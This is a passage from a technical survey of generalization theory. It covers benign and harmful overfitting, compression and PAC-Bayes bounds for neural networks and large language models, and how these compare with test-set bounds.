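Requiring zero training error does not alone repair the bound in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. Reversing the sign of the signal weights w_1 while keeping w_2 gives a classifier whose weight vector has the same length. It still fits every training example, with y h(x) = −4 + 32 = 28, but it mislabels almost every new input, so its training error is far below its true error. A bound based on length would have to be very precise to exclude such classifiers. If we scale all classifiers to a training margin of 1, the reversed one is 29% longer than the learned one. A classifier that uses only the noise features,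 and therefore guesses at random on new inputs, is only 6% longer.

### Bounds computed from the learned predictor

The sharp bound for interpolators also depends on knowing how the inputs are distributed, and Bartlett and Long proved that this knowledge is hard to do without. They consider any bound on the excess loss (the true loss minus the lowest possible one) that depends only on the learned predictor, n and δ, holds for a wide range of distributions, and does not worsen sharply as n grows. For some distributions with Gaussian inputs, the excess loss of the minimum-norm interpolator is at most a constant times 1/√n, yet for most sample sizes the bound stays above a positive constant at least half the time.

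The proof compares two kinds of data. In the first, the inputs are Gaussian and never repeat. In the second, all inputs come from a finite set drawn in advance from the same Gaussian distribution. If the sample is the same size as this set, about 37% of the set's points appear in the sample exactly once. On each of these points, the interpolator repeats one noisy label, so its expected loss on a fresh label is 2σ² instead of σ². The excess loss is therefore at least about 0.37σ².

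We can't tell from the learned predictor whether its training inputs were Gaussian or drawn from a finite set. When an input repeats, the interpolator depends only on the average of its labels, so we can merge the repeats. Bartlett and Long adjust the label noise in the Gaussian case so that the merged samples have the same distribution in both cases. A bound that is valid for the finite set must be large, and because it depends only on the predictor and the sample size, it must also be large for the Gaussian inputs.

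This result does not contradict Koehler and colleagues. They note that it rules out only bounds that cannot use the training error or the noise level, while their bound uses the fact that the training error is zero. They also assume Gaussian inputs, which excludes the finite set.

### When fitting noise does harm

Whether overfitting is benign depends on the data and on the kind of predictor. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for benign overfitting by interpolators that minimise norms other than the Euclidean norm. In the Euclidean case, these conditions match the junk-feature example, where the total variance of the noise features must be much smaller than n and the number of noise features much larger than n.

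An interpolator with a small norm can still generalize poorly. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) shows this for a fixed number of features and a norm that measures how rough a function is. Under standard assumptions about the noise, every interpolator whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has an excess loss that does not vanish as the sample grows. Even a smooth interpolator must bend to fit each noisy label, and with a fixed number of features, new inputs fall close to the training inputs, where this bending affects predictions.

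Some overfitting falls between benign and useless. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) calls overfitting tempered if the excess error is proportional to the noise level, and catastrophic if even a little noise ruins the predictions. It examines a classifier that takes a weighted vote of the training labels, where each label's weight is the distance from its training input to the new input, raised to the power −β. This classifier's overfitting is benign when β equals the number of features.

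*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* makes the philosophical objection that classical theory has a theorem linking the simplicity of a class to a small gap between training and test error, whereas newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual model, such as its low norm, without a comparable theorem. The bound for Gaussian inputs is a theorem of this kind, so the objection is too strong as a general statement. But the bound guarantees good prediction only when the variances of the features have the right pattern, and the Sobolev result shows that a low-norm model can predict badly without that pattern. The explanation therefore relies heavily on an assumption about the data, which is close to the original objection.

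Nagarajan and Kolter suggested algorithmic stability as an alternative to uniform convergence. It bounds the gap by how much the learned predictor changes when we replace one training example. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues that this approach also fails under benign overfitting. In the junk-feature example, replacing example i removes its noise from its private direction, so the prediction at x_i changes by about the size of the noise, while predictions and average loss on new inputs hardly change. A stability bound that covers the worst input therefore stays large.

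## Bounds that give informative numbers for neural networks

The random-label experiments show that a bound is uninformative for neural networks if it uses the same complexity term for every classifier in H, whether that term is log|H| or d log(en/d). The bounds that give useful numbers for neural networks assign each classifier its own complexity term, which can be small for a trained network even if it is large for most of the class.

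### A separate price for each classifier

The proof for finite classes allowed every classifier the same failure probability, δ/|H|, but the shares can be unequal. Before seeing the data, give each h in a countable class a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δP(h). By Hoeffding's inequality the gap of h exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²), which equals δP(h) when ε² = log(1/(δP(h)))/(2n). The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

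L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + sqrt( ( log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

With equal weights, the bound reduces to the one for finite classes. Statisticians call P a prior, but it need not express anyone's beliefs. The bound holds for any weights fixed before the data arrive, and a bad choice only makes it larger. The proof does not use symmetrisation or the growth function, so the bound holds even when the VC dimension is infinite.

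A code for classifiers gives a prior. Suppose we write each classifier h as a string of ℓ(h) bits, so that no string is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin until the tosses spell out a complete string, we get h with probability 2^(−ℓ(h)). These probabilities add up to at most 1, so we can use them as the weights P(h). The term log(1/P(h)) is then ℓ(h) log 2, or about 0.69 per bit.

Suppose we round each of the 11 parameters in the running example to 8 bits and use 6 more bits to record which of 64 precisions we chose. This 94-bit description gives a bound of 0.058 on the gap of the rounded classifier, compared with 0.143 from the standard theorem.

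With 50,000 training images, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 if the network's description is no longer than about 1,400 bits, and a gap of at most 0.5 if it is no longer than about 36,000 bits. The small Inception network takes 26 million bits at 16 bits per weight. A description that lists 50,000 binary labels gives a bound of 0.59, so a network that memorises its labels cannot get a useful guarantee this way.

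### Compressing a trained network

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, train networks to have short descriptions. The weights start at random values θ_0 and must end at θ_0 + Aw, where A is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of adjustable numbers. A program can regenerate θ_0 and A from a random seed, so the description needs only w. They round each entry of w to one of a few levels and use a code in which common levels take fewer bits. A longer w fits the data better but needs a longer description.

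Their best network for the MNIST digits takes up 0.38 kilobytes. The complexity term alone would be 13% in the formula above, but they use a sharper inequality of Catoni's and bound the error by 11.6%.

The bound falls much further if the prior P may depend on part of the data. We can train a network on some of the examples, choose P to favour networks whose difference from the trained one has a short description, and compute the bound on the remaining examples, which were not used to choose P. The table shows both kinds of bound at δ = 0.05.

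| Data set | Prior fixed before all data | Prior trained on part of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first bound below 100% for ImageNet, 96.5%. It suggests that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 kibibytes. The formula supports this, giving a bound of 36% for such a network with 1.28 million training images. By 2022 Lotfi and colleagues had compressed a network to 46 kilobytes, which makes the complexity term about 0.32. Most of their 93.5% bound must therefore come from the compressed network's training error.

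With shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% for every length of w, because a short w could not fit the labels and a long one took more bits than the data.

### Distributions over classifiers

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a probability distribution Q over H instead of a single classifier. The learner may choose Q after seeing the data, and to label an input, we draw a classifier from Q. The bound increases with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the mean of log(Q(h)/P(h)) over classifiers h drawn from Q, where P is a distribution over H fixed before seeing the data.

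The proof starts like Hoeffding's. For a fixed h and any λ > 0, the mean of exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h))) over samples is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). The bound still holds if we also average over h drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average over P for the observed sample is at most exp(λ²/(8n))/δ.

A change of measure then takes the place of the union bound. For any function f of the classifier, Jensen's inequality gives

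E_Q f ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P exp(f),

where E_Q and E_P are means over classifiers drawn from Q and P. Setting f = λ(L − L̂) and dividing by λ, we find that for all Q at once

E_Q L ≤ E_Q L̂ + ( KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) )/λ + λ/(8n).

We have to fix λ in advance. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) states a version without λ, in which the last two terms become sqrt( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ). If Q puts all its mass on a single classifier h, the divergence is log(1/P(h)) and the bound reduces to the weighted union bound, apart from the small term log(2√n).

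When many classifiers do equally well, the penalty is smaller for a distribution over them than for a single classifier. If the prior P gives probability 1/1,000 to the set of classifiers that fit the data, and Q is P restricted to that set, the divergence is log 1,000 = 6.9, however small the probability of each classifier. With n = 10,000 the penalty is 0.028. In a network with real-valued weights, each single setting of the weights has prior probability zero, so a Q concentrated on one setting has infinite divergence, but a Q spread over nearby settings has finite divergence. If P and Q are normal distributions with standard deviation s in every weight, centred on the initial and the trained weights, the divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2s². A larger s reduces the divergence, but if s is too large, classifiers drawn from Q fit the data less well.

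In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy started from a trained network and adjusted Q to minimise such a bound. Lotfi and colleagues credit them with the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network with random weights, which was 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. Rivasplata and colleagues later reached a bound of 2.2%.

### From the compressed network to the original

All these bounds apply to a compressed or randomised network, which is usually less accurate than the original. Bazinet and colleagues extend them to the original network f. If h is the simpler network, f can err only where h errs or the two disagree, so

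L(f) ≤ L(h) + P( f and h disagree ).

Estimating the disagreement requires new inputs but no labels. The table shows the resulting 99%-confidence bounds for a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 (a larger image network) on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm-based bound | 3.1 × 10^8 % | 3.8 × 10^21 % |
| Compressed network as h | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes network as h | 4.8% | 28.1% |
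| Network trained on a random subset as h | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Measured test error of f | 0.50% | 5.84% |

The random-subset method gives the smallest bounds because it uses the training examples outside the subset as an ordinary test set. The bound is also looser whenever h is worse than f. On CIFAR-10 the compressed network has a test error of 14.95%, so it must disagree with f on at least 9.1% of images, and no bound of this form can be below 24%.

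### Language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The model's loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore mix the model's prediction with a small share α of uniform guessing. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the loss then lies in an interval of length Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), and Δ multiplies the square root in the bound.

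They handle dependent tokens by treating each document as one example and averaging the loss over its tokens. The table shows their results for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, trained with different restrictions on the weights.

| Restriction on the weights | Bound (bits per token) | Loss on new text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-rank changes within a random subspace | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank changes only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
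| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| None | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The model with the best bound often writes ungrammatical text, and the bound for the ordinary model is vacuous.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of tokens, rather than documents, as n. The step-by-step proof of McDiarmid's inequality still works, however strongly the tokens depend on one another, if each step is the loss on the next token minus its mean given the earlier tokens.

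With this change, the theorem bounds the expected loss on a freshly drawn next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text, so it does not cover new contexts. If the context always determined the next token, a model that had memorised the text would do perfectly. The researchers used LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true distribution and found that the next token is often hard to predict, especially at the start of a sentence, so memorisation is not enough. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, their estimate of this loss had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks.

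On a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound for LLaMA2-7B with weights rounded to 2 bits is 4.28 bits per token, against 14.97 for uniform guessing. The bounds for the 13-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight models are 4.51 and 6.39. They are higher because the complexity term grows with the number of bits needed to store the weights. The smallest model takes 14 billion bits and the largest 140 billion, so their complexity terms are 0.064Δ and 0.20Δ, or 1.3 and 4.0 bits if Δ is 20 bits.

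Other work assumes that the dependence between training tokens is weak. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) includes a matrix that measures this dependence in the bound. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of weights with the number of sparse features that a model uses, about 16,000 for Gemma-2B. The bound on that model's loss is 13.60 bits, while its measured loss is 6.43 bits and guessing gives a loss of 17.97 bits.

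The tightest results for language models concern fine-tuning, where only the change to an existing model has to be described. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B on tasks whose answers a program can check. They first trained a large update without limiting its description length, then trained a small one to imitate it. The small update consists of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on this final update, so the search for it did not loosen the bound.

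The theorem gives a lower bound on expected accuracy on new prompts from the same distribution. The bound is the accuracy on 4,096 sampled prompts, with 64 random answers to each, minus a penalty for the length of the update and a smaller one for the sampling. The table shows the total penalty at δ = 0.05.

| Task | Prompts | Length in bits | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
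| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.084 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

The guaranteed accuracy is between 9 and 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy. The guarantee requires the base model to be independent of the prompts, so it would fail if Qwen3.5-4B had seen these problem sets in pretraining.

The choice of prior matters most for small samples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers bounds for learners that only search for a good prompt. With equal weights on all prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the natural log of the inverse prior weight is 216, and 100 examples give a vacuous penalty of 1.05. A prior that encodes natural-sounding prompts in 4 bits per token lowers the penalty to 0.54.

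### The weights that training visits

A bound can cover all the networks that training passes through, rather than just one. Leroux and colleagues give a PAC-Bayes bound in which P and Q are distributions over sets of classifiers, and Rademacher complexity reappears in the bound.

For a fixed set W, let f(W) be the largest gap in W minus twice the empirical complexity of its loss class. By symmetrisation f(W) has a mean of at most zero, and replacing one example changes it by at most 3/n. The argument behind McDiarmid's inequality then bounds the mean of exp(λf(W)) by exp(9λ²/(8n)), and the change of measure does the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean over Q of the largest gap is at most

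E_Q [ 2R̂_n(loss class of W) ] + ( KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) )/λ + 9λ/(8n).

If P and Q both put all their mass on the same fixed set, the divergence is zero and the bound reduces to the usual Rademacher bound. If every set contains a single classifier, the complexity is zero and the bound reduces to a PAC-Bayes bound with slightly worse constants. The divergence measures how much the visited set depends on the data. Without this term, we could take W to be the final classifier alone and wrongly conclude that no learner has a gap, including the memorising learner, whose gap is 0.8.

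The stability-based bounds in the survey replace the divergence, which is intractable in practice, with a number β. They assume that replacing J examples changes the losses along the path by at most Jβ, on average over the algorithm's randomness. For losses between 0 and 1, one of them limits the mean largest gap to

β^(1/3) ( 4 + 2 E sqrt(2 log(1 + KT)) ),

where T adds up the edge lengths, raised to a power of at most 1, of the shortest tree that connects the visited weights, and K is a scale factor that grows with n. Even if β is as small as 1/n and the logarithm is only 10, the bound is 0.35 for 50,000 images.

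### Compared with a test set

A test-set bound is a special case of the weighted union bound. Once training is over, P can put all its weight on the final classifier, so the penalty for choosing among classifiers is zero. With 10,000 fresh examples, only the 0.012 from Hoeffding's inequality remains.

None of the bounds computed from training data comes close to this. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Bazinet and colleagues set aside 9,000 images to measure disagreement. With labels, those images alone would have bounded the error of f by about 6.4%, compared with 17.4% for their best method. Zhu and colleagues ran each training stage for 200 steps of 64 prompts, or 12,800 prompts, so most of their hundreds of thousands of prompts were not used in training. Measuring accuracy on 4,096 of the unused prompts would give a bound with a penalty of 0.019 instead of 0.060 to 0.109. They prove a version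 of this bound for prompts from a different distribution, and it does not depend on the length of the update.

A PAC-Bayes bound whose prior was trained on part of the data is close to a test-set bound. On CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained their PAC-Bayes network on 60% or 70% of the training set. The divergence between the prior and the posterior was then only 1.6, so the remaining data hardly changed the network and served mainly to test it. Lotfi and colleagues made the same objection in 2022. They trained a network on part of the data, applied Hoeffding's inequality to its error on the rest, and got a bound that matched or beat earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with data-trained priors. They conclude that only a prior chosen without using any of the training data can help to explain why networks generalise.

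A bound computed from training data requires no separate labelled examples. It also holds for all classifiers at once, so a learner can minimise it or check it any number of times, unlike a guarantee from a test set, which weakens with repeated use. In the experiments so far, however, compression has reduced accuracy more than setting aside some of the data would.

The stronger argument for such bounds is that they can explain why a network generalises. A low test error shows that it does, while a compression bound also derives this from the network's short description given the prior. Networks trained on random labels have no such short description, so the bound does not guarantee that they generalise.

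### Predicting which network generalises better

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly, but norm-based measures do this badly. Bazinet and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues for the finding that such measures sometimes correlate negatively with generalisation.

Compression bounds only sometimes rank models in the order of their performance. Among the three restricted versions of GPT-2 small, the order of the bounds matches the order of the losses on new text, but the unrestricted model has by far the worst bound and the lowest loss. For ordinary pretrained GPT-2 models with rounded weights, the 2024 bounds rise from 7.61 bits at 124 million weights to 10.47 at 774 million, although the larger models do better on other tasks. The same researchers trained three models on antibody sequences, and the one with the lowest validation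 loss, 0.28, had the highest bound. In these comparisons, the number of bits needed to store the weights affects the bounds more than the differences in performance do.

The bounds are more informative for comparing networks with the same number of weights. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. The convolutional network had the better bound on CIFAR-10, consistent with its better accuracy. After they scrambled the positions of the pixels, which destroys the local structure that convolutions exploit, the convolutional network became harder to compress and had the worse bound. Networks built to treat rotated images alike also had better bounds on rotated digits than networks without this property. The researchers claim only that compressible networks generalise, and a network that is hard to compress may generalise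 just as well.
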